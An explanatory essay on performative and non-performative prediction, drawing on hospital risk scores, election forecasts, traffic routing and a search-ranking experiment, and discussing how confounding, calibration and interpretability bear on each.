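# Performative and non-performative prediction, and what interpretability does in each

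## Predictions that change their outcome and predictions that do not

Predictive models use known information to estimate something unknown, such as tomorrow's weather or a patient's chance of surviving the month. Standard statistical methods assume that the estimate does not affect the outcome. This assumption holds for rain forecasts, because publishing a forecast does not change whether it rains. It usually fails for hospital risk scores, because doctors use them to decide whom to admit, and admitted patients get different care, which affects who survives.

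A *performative* prediction affects the outcome it predicts. A *non-performative* prediction is one whose outcome would be the same if nobody saw the prediction or acted on it.

Heart failure care offers a well-documented example of performative prediction. Emergency doctors who cannot judge a patient's prognosis may admit low-risk patients and send home high-risk ones. To address this, researchers in Ontario derived a risk model from the records of about 12,500 patients at 86 hospitals, using variables such as age, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and arrival by ambulance (*Performance of Emergency Heart Failure Mortality Risk Grade in the Emergency Department*). *Trial of an Intervention to Improve Acute Heart Failure Outcomes* (Lee, Straus and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of acting on a score of this kind. Ten Ontario hospitals switched, at randomly assigned dates, from usual care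 to a procedure in which an algorithm sorted patients by risk of death. Low-risk patients went home within three days with outpatient follow-up, and high-risk patients stayed in hospital. Within 30 days, 12.1% of patients under the new procedure had died or been admitted to hospital for a cardiovascular cause, compared with 14.5% under usual care (adjusted hazard ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.99).

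Part of the change was a drop in early discharge of high-risk patients, from 27% to 19%, according to a summary of the trial by Latifi, a hospital physician. Latifi cautions that the hospitals adopted the score and the follow-up care together, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from each. It is good evidence that the two together changed outcomes, but weaker evidence about the effect of the score alone.

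The score affects patients only through the people who use it, which is why Liu, Raji, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems*, regard prediction systems in use as policy interventions. The same formula can therefore be performative in one setting and not in another. When the Ontario researchers fitted their model to records from 2004 to 2007, its predictions could not affect anyone, because those patients had already lived or died. Whether a prediction is performative also depends on which outcome is meant, since a rain forecast changes how many commuters get wet but not whether it rains.

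### The umbrella and the rain dance

In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare two decisions about rain. A policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to invest in a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work. The second policymaker only needs to know how likely rain is, but the first needs to know whether dancing causes it.

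Let Y be the outcome (rain), X₀ the action, and π(X₀, Y) the payoff, which the decision-maker knows how to calculate once X₀ and Y are given. The payoff changes with the action as follows:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the action's direct effect on the payoff, with the outcome held fixed. Its value depends on Y, since an umbrella is useful only in the rain, so computing it requires a forecast of Y. The product (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀) is the action's effect on the payoff through the outcome, and computing it requires knowing how the action affects the outcome. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0, the product is zero, and a forecast is enough. For the rain dance, Kleinberg and colleagues set ∂π/∂X₀ to zero, since a dance is worth nothing apart from any rain it brings, and only the product remains.

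Suppose getting soaked reduces a commuter's comfort by 10 units and carrying an umbrella reduces it by 1. The umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain exceeds 10%. By contrast, a farmer who values rain at 100 units and is deciding whether to hold a rain dance needs to know how many percentage points the dance would add to the chance of rain. Even an accurate forecast of 30% doesn't provide that number.

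The rain forecast is non-performative because ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero, since taking an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. A forecast can change its outcome only through what people do in response, so if nothing they do affects the outcome, neither does the forecast. In the heart failure case, ∂Y/∂X₀ is not zero and is not meant to be, because doctors admit patients in order to change what happens to them.

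That the term is zero is an empirical claim, and making it plausible can take some work. *Prediction Policy Problems* uses hip and knee replacements as its medical example. They are painful to recover from and benefit only patients who live long enough to enjoy the new joint, so the paper treats the choice of patients as a problem of predicting who is likely to die within the year anyway. Because surgery itself can kill, Kleinberg and colleagues left out deaths in the first month (1.4% of some 98,000 recipients) and predicted deaths in the eleven months after that (another 4.2%). This excludes the most obvious way the operation could cause the predicted deaths, but it does not prove that there is no other way, and the accuracy of the mortality model has no bearing on whether there is.

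When the causal term vanishes, only the predicted value affects the decision, so the model's coefficients need not be unbiased or causal. Suppose a regression estimates one variable's coefficient as 1 ± 0.001 and another's as 4 ± 10. Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, predicts with both estimates unchanged. A forecaster might instead shrink the 4 towards zero, accepting some bias in exchange for much less noise, and many machine-learning methods do this automatically. The resulting model may predict better, but its coefficients are not reliable estimates of what each variable does.

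### From Morgenstern to machine learning

Economists worried about performative predictions long before the term reached computer science. In a 1928 book, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern attacked the business forecasts then in fashion, including those of the Harvard Economic Service. According to *Fortune Tellers* (Friedman, 2014), he argued that the economy was too complex to show regular patterns, and that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern used the example of Professor Moriarty pursuing Sherlock Holmes, in which each man's best move depends on what he thinks the other expects him to do, and so on without end.

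The sociologist Robert Merton described the opposite effect in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He imagines a sound and fairly liquid bank that becomes the subject of a rumour of insolvency. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Predicting the return of Halley's comet, by contrast, does not affect its orbit. Merton saw that an error like the false rumour is hard to correct from experience, because the prophet can cite the bank's failure as proof of having been right all along. In a footnote, he calls the reverse case a "suicidal prophecy".

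A performative prediction is *self-fulfilling* if it moves the outcome towards what was predicted, and *self-defeating* if it moves the outcome away. Traffic forecasts are often self-defeating. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), points out that drivers who hear that a route is clear switch to it and fill it up. A self-defeating prediction can also be desirable, as when a heart patient's high risk score leads a hospital to admit the patient, who survives because of it.

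Merton required the original belief to be false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, finds that hard to apply because the belief is often neither true nor false before anyone acts. Biggs instead asks whether a different belief would have led to a different result. For example, a teacher may think a pupil is gifted, teach accordingly, and see the pupil do well. The belief helped to create the result if the pupil would have done poorly under a teacher who expected little, but merely reflected ability if the pupil would have done well anyway. In both cases the teacher sees a promising pupil and then good marks, and naturally concludes that the ability was there from the start.

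Merton also held that this pattern occurs only in human affairs. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed, and *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) reports his counterexample, a fire-control system, which aims a gun and obeys only natural laws. Grünbaum's view fits the definitions used here better, because performativity requires only a causal path from the prediction to the outcome, and a machine that acts on a forecast provides one just as a crowd does.

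Morgenstern had argued that a forecast must fail because people react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. They called a prediction *private* if the forecaster keeps it back, so that it cannot affect the result, and *public* if people hear it and may act on it. Let P be the public prediction and p the result. The response function R gives the result of each prediction the forecaster might announce, so p = R(P). If R is flat, every announcement leads to the same result, and the prediction is non-performative even though everybody has heard it. Otherwise, the forecaster needs a value of P that comes true after it is announced, and Grunberg and Modigliani proved that one exists under fairly mild conditions.

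Even if some forecast would remain correct once announced, the forecaster still has to find it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) stresses how much the forecaster would have to know to do so, including how far the public will believe the announcement. It also argues that whether expectations fulfil or defeat themselves depends on the kind of people who respond. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, and tend to make expectations self-fulfilling. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a jam, and tend to make expectations self-defeating.

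Machine learning theory usually assumes that cases come from a fixed distribution, meaning that each combination of features and outcome occurs with a fixed frequency, and that a model is fitted to that distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) lets the distribution depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, such as the weights in a risk score, then D(θ) is the distribution that results when people make decisions with that model. When D(θ) is the same for every θ, the predictions are non-performative and the usual theory applies unchanged. Morgenstern considered a single forecast about the whole economy, whereas a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the causal effect to those individual predictions.

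### What changes in the data

People who maintain a model often first encounter performativity as *distribution shift*, a change after training in how features and outcomes are distributed or related. Many shifts have causes unrelated to the model. For example, a recommender trained on last year's sales gets worse as an online shop adds products and customers' tastes change. The usual remedy is to retrain on newer data, which can work well for shifts with outside causes, provided conditions don't change faster than the model is retrained. When using the model causes the shift, each retrained version may shift the data again.

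Performativity also complicates *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. (A calibrated forecast can still be useless, as when a forecaster says 30% every morning in a town where it rains on 30% of days.) Calibration is easy to check for rain because the forecast does not affect the weather. A performative prediction can change the outcomes, so one must decide which outcomes its probabilities should match. Suppose a score assigns a 30% risk of death to each of 100 patients, and 30 of them would die under usual care. If the hospital acts on the score and 22 die, the score looks too pessimistic, even though it correctly predicted the death rate under usual care, which is what it had learned to predict.

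Acting on a prediction can also make it too low. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank estimates that an applicant has an elevated risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. The bank's model therefore underestimates the defaults that follow from acting on it.

### Observing a value and setting it

*Confounding* is a correlation between two things that arises, wholly or partly, because something else influences both. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay on what people want from understandable models, mentions a case from vaccination. In a simple model that predicts influenza, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. Frail people are more likely to get the vaccine and more likely to fall ill:

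```
             frailty
            /       \
           v         v
  vaccination -----> influenza
```

Each arrow points from a cause to its effect. The arrow along the bottom is the effect of the vaccine itself. The path through frailty is the confounding, and it connects vaccination with illness even if the vaccine does nothing. Here are invented figures for 2,000 people, half of them frail, in which the vaccine protects everyone to some degree:

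| | Fell ill, vaccinated | Fell ill, unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Robust | 4 of 200 (2%) | 32 of 800 (4%) |
| Everyone | 164 of 1,000 (16.4%) | 92 of 1,000 (9.2%) |

Vaccinated people fall ill nearly twice as often as unvaccinated people, even though the vaccine lowers the risk among both the frail and the robust. The bottom row shows how likely illness is among people observed to be vaccinated or unvaccinated. A health service planning a campaign needs to know how many people would fall ill if it vaccinated everybody or nobody. If frailty is the only common cause of vaccination and illness, 11% would fall ill if everybody were vaccinated (20% of the frail half and 2% of the robust half), and 17% if nobody were. Statisticians write the probability of illness among people observed to be vaccinated as P(ill | vaccinated), and the probability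 if everybody were vaccinated as P(ill | do(vaccinated)), where "do" marks a value that someone has set from outside.

Both numbers are correct. An insurer who only wants to forecast claims, and who knows nothing about frailty, is right to treat vaccination as a sign of higher risk. A health service that relied on the same figure would advise against a vaccine that works. As with the umbrella and the rain dance, forecasting needs P(ill | vaccinated), while choosing an action meant to change the outcome needs P(ill | do(vaccinated)).

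Deploying a model is also a case of setting. Perdomo and colleagues note that D(θ) can be read as the distribution that results from applying a "do" to the model's own parameters. Records from before the hospital had a score describe patients under the old way of deciding, who may not resemble the patients the hospital will see under the new one.

### Three things people mean by interpretability

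*Interpretability* is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from inputs to outputs. In the strictest sense, a model is interpretable if a person could take its inputs and parameters and work through every step of the calculation in reasonable time, a test proposed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A points score with ten entries passes this test, but a neural network with millions of parameters fails it. A linear model with thousands of variables also fails, though people often call linear models interpretable regardless of size.

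Interpretability can also mean explaining a model's output afterwards, when the model is one whose workings nobody can follow. The explanation may be a sentence in ordinary language, a map of the parts of an image that most affected the output, or a set of similar past cases. It may be useful even if it doesn't describe how the model computes its output.

People often want to learn about causes from an interpretable model, such as what would happen to a patient, borrower or pupil if somebody acted differently. Neither a readable model nor an added explanation is enough to provide that knowledge. The vaccination coefficient is easy to read, but its sign depends on which other variables the modeller included. A doctor can see exactly how much arrival by ambulance counts in a heart failure score, but sending the same patient by taxi would not improve the patient's heart. If every orange object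 in the training pictures is a basketball, a classifier may come to label anything orange a basketball. An added explanation that points to the colour would then describe the classifier correctly without showing what makes something a basketball.

Reading a model can still suggest a cause worth testing or raise a suspicion, as when a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as safer than others, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. Testing a cause requires an experiment or assumptions about what causes what, and an experiment doesn't require knowing how the model works. Lee and colleagues learned what happens to patients when hospitals adopt a risk score and follow-up care by randomising when the hospitals began, and they would have learned as much if they had been unable to inspect the algorithm.

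## How to tell whether a prediction affects its outcome

To find out whether a prediction is performative, one has to trace what happens between the moment somebody issues it and the moment somebody records the outcome. Four questions do most of the work:

1. What exactly is the outcome, and when will someone record it?
2. Who will see the prediction or make decisions with it?
3. What would each of them do differently if they saw another prediction, or none?
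4. Could that difference reach the outcome before someone records it?

If the answer to the last question is no for every entry on the list, the prediction is non-performative. The list should include machines, such as a program that orders more stock when forecast demand rises.

Suppose a weather service forecasts that a hurricane will come ashore near a certain town on Thursday. Residents board up their windows, the mayor orders an evacuation and the hospital moves its patients inland. None of this affects the hurricane, so the forecast of its path is non-performative. But all three responses affect the number of deaths. If an official's prediction of 200 deaths leads the town to evacuate in time, perhaps ten people die.

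Timing can also change the answer. Suppose a hospital score predicts death within 30 days of discharge, and its only consequence is a clinic appointment six weeks after discharge. The score cannot change deaths within 30 days, though it may change deaths within a year. The answer also depends on how the outcome is recorded. A score used to choose which restaurants to inspect will change the number of violations on file, even if the kitchens stay the same.

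### How predictions reach outcomes

In the most familiar case, a prediction affects its outcome because an official acts on it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two hospital models. One predicts readmission, and its predictions can be self-defeating because staff may respond to a high risk by arranging follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The other predicts death, and a high predicted risk can be self-fulfilling if it leads staff to withdraw life-saving treatment.

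*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) formalizes cases like these. A person's features x come from a fixed distribution, the model produces a prediction p from x, and the distribution of the outcome y depends on both x and p. For example, a readmission score doesn't change a patient's age or test results at discharge, but it may affect the chance of readmission by changing what the hospital does next. If y depends only on x, the prediction is non-performative.

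The person a prediction is about may also respond to it, even if no official does. A pupil who learns that a model gives them a 30% chance of passing an exam may study harder or give up, so the direction of the effect is hard to guess. Hiding the score from teachers does not prevent this if pupils can see it.

People may also alter their data to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical family that learns that a model uses the number of books at home to predict pupils' success, and buys more books. In the standard theory, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarise, people change their features when the better score is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. If books are cheap and a better score helps a child get into university, many families will buy them.

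Whether this makes the score performative depends on whether the outcome changes. If the books stay unread and nobody treats the child differently, the child's marks do not change, and the score is non-performative with respect to marks. It will still become less accurate, because owning many books no longer indicates what it did in the training data. (Under the broader machine learning definition, a change in features alone counts as performative, because Perdomo and colleagues' D(θ) covers both features and outcomes.) Altered data can also affect the outcome by changing how an official treats the person. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, patients exaggerate their symptoms so that the hospital will class them as high-risk and give them extra follow-up care.

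Finally, a whole public may respond to a published forecast. Van Basshuysen argues in *Performative Power in Science* that the strength of the effect depends on how many people the forecast reaches, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to what they do. A forecast that a cryptocurrency will soar has little effect if it reaches only people who would never buy one. The effect may also appear only above a threshold, in which case a test that used only mild forecasts would miss it. For example, a bank can pay out a moderate number of worried depositors, so a forecast that the bank might fail may have no effect until it alarms enough of them to start a run.

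Comparing people who saw a prediction with people who did not works well for measuring the effects of most individual scores, but it can fail badly for public forecasts. A risk score mainly affects the person it describes, unless patients compete for the same beds. A published forecast affects the outcome through the combined response of many people, so it can affect someone who never saw it. For example, a driver without a navigation app still sits in the traffic jam that the app's users create.

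### Traffic

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all see the same fast route on their navigation systems. Suppose the main road takes 40 minutes however many people use it, and a country road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars. On an ordinary night, 200 cars use the country road and the trip takes 24 minutes. If a navigation service forecasts 24 minutes and 1,000 extra drivers take the country road, the trip takes 44 minutes. A forecast of 35 minutes might attract only 550 extra drivers, and the trip would then take 35 minutes. The response function therefore gives R(24) = 44 and R(35) = 35.

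A traffic forecast affects traffic through drivers' responses to it, and is likely to be self-defeating. The size of the effect depends on how many drivers use the service. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a large service's forecasts will affect traffic less if a competitor takes some of its users.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) suggests gauging the effect by taking a sample of n drivers, counting the number m who changed their route because of the predictions, and calculating m/n. This ratio helps answer the third question above but not the fourth. A thousand extra cars add 20 minutes to the country road in the example but might add no time on an empty motorway. The argument that traffic forecasts defeat themselves describes a convincing mechanism, but measuring the size of the effect would require comparing travel times with and without the forecast.

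### Epidemics

A forecast from the summer of 2014 projected that there might be 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The real number was far lower. An account quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* describes the forecast as a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response. If so, the forecast was self-defeating, because it prompted officials to act and their actions reduced the number of cases.

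The evidence for this is weak. There was only one epidemic, and governments had other reasons to act, including the rising number of cases. The low final count does not show that the forecast was wrong, because the forecast described an epidemic without further intervention.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, models could have influenced infections through policy or directly, through people who heard the projections, and these two channels are hard to separate. Van Basshuysen notes that people began keeping their distance before government orders took effect, so the orders did not cause all of the distancing. The early distancing may not have been a response to models, though, because people were also hearing about deaths and full hospitals. To separate the effect of the projections from the effect of this news, one would need to compare places at a similar stage of the epidemic where people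 had seen different projections.

### Elections

The evidence is better for election forecasts because researchers can show different forecasts to randomly chosen people. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) studied forecasts that give a candidate's probability of winning. These probabilities look more decisive than vote shares. In their first experiment, an expected 55% of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of victory.

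In that experiment, 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel read about an invented Senate race. People who saw an expected vote share of 55% thought on average that the candidate would get 56.5%. People who saw the equivalent 87% chance of winning thought on average that the candidate would get 64.6%. About 93% of participants said they would vote, whichever kind of forecast they saw. The forecasts changed the vote share people expected, but there was little sign that they affected whether people intended to vote.

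People can say they would vote without paying anything, so the second experiment made voting cost money. Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play five rounds of a game with two teams. Each player started with $15 and could pay $1 to vote, which raised their team's chance of winning. Each member of the winning team gained $2, and each member of the losing team lost $2. Before deciding, players saw a vote share and a probability of victory, which the researchers had drawn at random within set ranges. A probability 20 points from even odds reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points from even odds reduced it by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2). The vote share had no detectable effect.

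Voting cost $1 and winning paid $4 more than losing, so a player interested only in money should have voted if the chance of casting the deciding vote was above 25%. Players seem instead to have judged loosely whether either side could still win. In a follow-up with 238 people, telling players that their group had roughly 32 members rather than roughly 512 made no detectable difference.

Because the probabilities were random, nothing else about the players or the teams can explain the link with voting, so the experiment is strong evidence that forecasts affected voting in the game. It is much weaker evidence about real elections, where people also vote out of duty or loyalty to a party. For real elections, Westwood and colleagues cite a natural experiment by Morton and colleagues in French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release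 of exit polls. But exit polls report how people have already voted, so they leave far less doubt about who will win than a forecast does.

These forecasts predict who wins, not turnout, and lower turnout changes the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. In the game, Westwood and colleagues found no evidence that the effect depended on whether the forecast favoured a player's side. They suggest that the US presidential election of 2016 may have been different, because the audiences of forecasting websites leaned left and most forecasts strongly favoured Hillary Clinton. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points and Pennsylvania by 0.7. The forecasts may have been self-defeating, by keeping more of Clinton's supporters than Donald Trump's at home, but the experiments do not establish that they were.

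A forecast can come true and still have affected the outcome. Herbert Simon, who studied the same problem as Grunberg and Modigliani in 1954, applied it to election polls. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes his argument that some published forecast will always come true without changing the winner, but that another may come true and change the winner. Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote without a forecast. A pollster announces 53%, a few more people back the likely winner, and the candidate gets 53%. If the pollster had announced 44% instead, discouraged supporters might have stayed home and left the candidate with 44%, and that forecast would have looked just as accurate.

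Prediction markets now show similar numbers to many more people. The betting exchange Kalshi agreed to share its odds with CNN and CNBC, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). Before the 2026 midterms, Fortune (2026) reported that traders might bet billions of dollars on the results, and that election officials planned to explain to voters that odds are not polls or vote counts. Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* raises the concern that poor odds could discourage a candidate's supporters from voting.

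The US commodities regulator had made a similar argument in court. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* reports that an appeals court found the regulator had too little concrete evidence at that stage, though it did not dismiss the concern. The regulator dropped its appeal in May 2025. The voting game gives some reason to take the concern seriously, since market odds, like the forecasts in the game, are probabilities of winning. But the players believed their forecasts came from a poll of the participants, and voters may trust a market price more or less than a poll.

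### Financial markets

On the night of the 2018 US midterms, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives, because partial vote counts biased its model's estimate. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields briefly rose by two to four hundredths of a percentage point. Since the forecast was a mistake, the episode is a little like an experiment. But traders could see the same partial counts and may have misread them in the same way.

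When investors expect a share to rise, they buy it, which raises the price at once and makes their forecast self-fulfilling. A forecast that later buyers will earn a good return is self-defeating, because the price has already gone up. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) cites studies showing that patterns in past returns lose predictive power once they become widely known. This fits the idea that trading on a pattern removes it. But researchers who search old data for patterns will also find some that were partly luck, and those would fade even if nobody traded on them. The paper also gives the example of August 2007, when many funds using similar trading signals lost money at the same time.

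### Withholding and randomising predictions

Van Basshuysen proposes measuring performativity by how far a prediction moves the outcome from what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the same case with and without the prediction, so one has to compare different cases.

Records from before anyone used the model cannot provide it. Schmitt proves this with a simple equation:

Y = μ + βA + ε

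Here Y is the next price change, μ is the part that past data can predict, A is the trade that the forecast leads someone to make, β is the effect of that trade on the price, and ε is noise. Before anyone trades on the forecast, A is always zero. Every value of β then fits the records equally well, and more records of the same kind do not help. If someone varies A at random, an ordinary regression can estimate β. (Records from after people began to act also contain variation in A, but people had reasons for acting as they did, which brings in confounding.)

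The simplest experiment is to calculate a score for everybody but show it for only a random half. Suppose a hospital finds 1,000 patients with a high predicted risk of readmission, and doctors see the scores of 500 of them. If 20% of those 500 return within a month, compared with 26% of the others, the estimated effect of showing the score is a drop of six percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about one point to eleven. The patients whose scores were hidden also show how accurate the score is when nobody acts on it.

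Withholding a prediction shows how having one affects the outcome. Learning how the outcome varies with the number announced requires varying the number, as Westwood and colleagues did in a game. Giving real doctors or drivers false numbers is rarely acceptable. A safer option is to vary what happens to cases near a threshold, or the order of items that a model rates almost equally.

Randomising individuals fails when people affect one another. If a navigation service showed its forecast to a random half of drivers, both halves would drive in the same traffic, and a comparison between them would miss most of the effect. The service could instead switch the forecast off on randomly chosen evenings. In a hospital, what doctors learn from the scores they see may change how they treat patients whose scores are hidden. Randomising whole hospitals, as in the Ontario trial, reduces that problem.

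### An experiment on search rankings

A search engine's ranking is in effect a prediction of which results the user will find most relevant. A click is the usual evidence that the prediction was right, but people may click on a result because it is ranked first. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the size of this effect without help from the search companies.

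The question mattered in a competition case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Part of the dispute was about how much traffic a website loses when it moves down the page.

The researchers wrote a Chrome extension. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page, chose an arrangement at random, applied it and then showed the page. This took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. On Google, some searches kept the normal page. In others, the extension swapped two of the top three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. If a participant repeated a search, the extension showed the same arrangement, so that reloading the page would not reveal the experiment. The extension recorded the position of each click,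 but not the search terms or the websites visited.

Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 participants made 56,971 clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues discarded clicks from each person's first four days, when awareness of the study might have affected their behaviour, and clicks on pages that the extension could not read reliably. This left 45,625 clicks, about 99% of them on Google. The table shows what happened on Google to the result that normally came first.

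| Change to the page | Loss of clicks for the normal first result |
|---|---|
| Swapped with the second result | 44% (from 43% of clicks to 24%) |
| Swapped with the third result | More than half (27 percentage points) |
| Shopping box added | 23% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added | 44% |
| Shopping box added, and result moved down one place | 53% |
| Advertisements and shopping box added, and result moved down one place | 66% |

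The last four rows cover only searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, about 3% of the total. The extension never added anything, so the researchers worked out the effect of adding a box by comparing normal pages with pages where they had hidden it.

Under every arrangement, whichever result came first got the most clicks. The click records alone would therefore have seemed to confirm every ranking, including the ones the researchers had scrambled. Still, Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when the extension moved them there, so the ranking did reflect relevance, and being first added more clicks.

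Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use the results to estimate *performative power*, the largest average change in outcomes that a firm could cause through any action open to it. In symbols:

PP = max over a of the average over q of E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

Here q is a search, z₀(q) records whether the user clicks the normal first result on the usual page, zₐ(q) records the same under another arrangement a, and E is the average over chance. Swapping two results is one of several available actions, so its effect of 0.19 clicks per search is a lower bound on the firm's power. The researchers also give a hypothetical example in which a shopping site gets 80% of its referrals from Google and is among the top two results for 70% of those. If a change in layout removes about 53% of the affected clicks, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

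Randomisation makes the causal claim convincing for these participants. They were people the researchers knew or contacted, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone, although the European Commission had found a similar effect in the UK for a drop of two places. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. The design also assumes that a changed page does not affect people's behaviour in later searches. This is plausible for small, occasional swaps, but if a search engine kept putting poor results first, users might learn to look further down the page.

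### Weak, delayed and growing effects

Weak effects are hard to detect. In the readmission example, 500 patients in each group were just enough to detect a drop of six percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 26% to 25%, the hospital would need about 30,000 in each group. A small trial that finds no difference therefore does not show that a prediction is non-performative. Sometimes reasoning can limit how large the effect could be. Schmitt proves a bound on the gap between a model's error in passive use and its error in active use, which depends on the size of the actions the model prompts and how sensitive the outcome is to them. A simple rule that guides an enormous fund may affect prices much more than a complicated model that guides a few small trades, which may have almost no effect.

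A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. If a score changes the treatment of one patient in a hundred, the overall death rate will hardly change, even if the new treatment saves or kills some of those patients.

A well-run experiment can miss delayed effects. Suppose a bank charges some borrowers more because of a risk score and counts defaults after a year. It will not count borrowers who use up their savings in the first year and default in the second. The score has no effect on first-year defaults but affects defaults over the life of the loan. It may also affect later predictions, since a default goes into the borrower's credit record and lowers the next score. Fybish and Susnjak note that such loops may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time. The most direct way to find these delayed effects is to keep a group without scores and follow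 it for as long as the outcome matters.

A forecast can also become performative as more people act on it. Schmitt illustrates this with two models that forecast returns from the same signal. One predicts the full movement the signal implies, and the other predicts only a quarter of it. When nobody trades on the forecasts, the first model is much more accurate, with an average squared error of 0.25 compared with 0.81. In the example, trading pushes returns against the forecast, and more so as adoption rises. The two models do equally well at about 44% of full adoption. At full adoption, the first model's error is 2.07 and the second's is 0.42. The market is invented, but the example shows how a model can be more accurate in every test on past data and still be the worse choice once many people use it.

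A prediction can start to affect its outcome without anybody deciding to deploy the model. For example, a ward manager might start using a score calculated only for research to decide which patients get the next free beds.

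## When the outcome is unaffected: confounding, shortcuts and the uses of interpretability

If a prediction does not affect its outcome, a forecaster can use any correlation that will last, whatever produces it. The insurer in the vaccination example treats vaccination as a sign of higher risk. This will still work next winter if frail people are still more likely than robust people to get the vaccine and to fall ill. An insurer who dropped the variable because the vaccine does not cause influenza would forecast 12.8% for everybody, which is too low for vaccinated people and too high for the rest.

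If Y is the outcome and X the observed features, a model that estimates P(Y | X) well stays calibrated as long as P(Y | X) stays the same, whether or not the features cause the outcome.

Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, gives a starker example in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). A model that predicted deaths in hospital relied on features such as a visit from a priest. Doctors want to know why a patient is going to die, and may distrust a prediction explained by a priest's visit. Shah thinks ignoring the model would be a mistake. If it was right nine of the last ten times it predicted death within 24 hours, he argues, the hospital should call the family.

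Calling the family is worth doing if the prediction is right, and it does not affect whether the patient dies, just as taking an umbrella does not affect whether it rains. Choosing a treatment is different because a doctor cannot learn from the score which drug might help. A priest's visit may predict death, but keeping priests off the ward would save nobody. The prediction would also become performative if doctors began to withdraw treatment because of it.

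A priest's visit predicts death because people send for a priest when someone is visibly dying. A hospital could still weaken this long-standing correlation. Suppose a priest visits 100 patients a month, and 90 of them die within a day. The hospital then hires a chaplain who also greets new arrivals, and 1,000 patients a month now get a visit. If the extra 900 all survive the day after their visit, a visit indicates a 9% risk of dying within a day, down from 90%.

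### A mark in the corner of the image

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts well in the training data but has no stable link to the outcome. Suppose a hospital has two scanners. One is on a ward for very sick patients and prints a small mark in the corner of each image. The other is in the outpatient clinic and prints no mark. Each produces 1,000 images a year, and doctors find a certain disease in 40% of the marked images and 4% of the unmarked ones. A model that uses only the mark, forecasting 40% when it is present and 4% when it is absent, is perfectly calibrated. If the hospital then swaps the scanners, the model will forecast 40% for outpatients and 4% for the very sick patients on the ward.

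| | Forecast | Disease found before the swap | Disease found after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked images | 40% | 400 of 1,000 | 40 of 1,000 |
| Unmarked images | 4% | 40 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| All images | 22% on average | 440 of 2,000 | 440 of 2,000 |

A hospital that compared only the totals would miss the problem, because the average forecast still matches the overall rate of disease. Checking each group separately reveals it, because only 4% of the patients given a 40% risk now have the disease. The *Brier score* also reveals it. This score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The model's score rises from 0.139 before the swap to 0.269 after it. Forecasting 22% for every patient would have scored 0.172 in both periods, so using the mark improved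 the forecasts before the swap and made them worse afterward.

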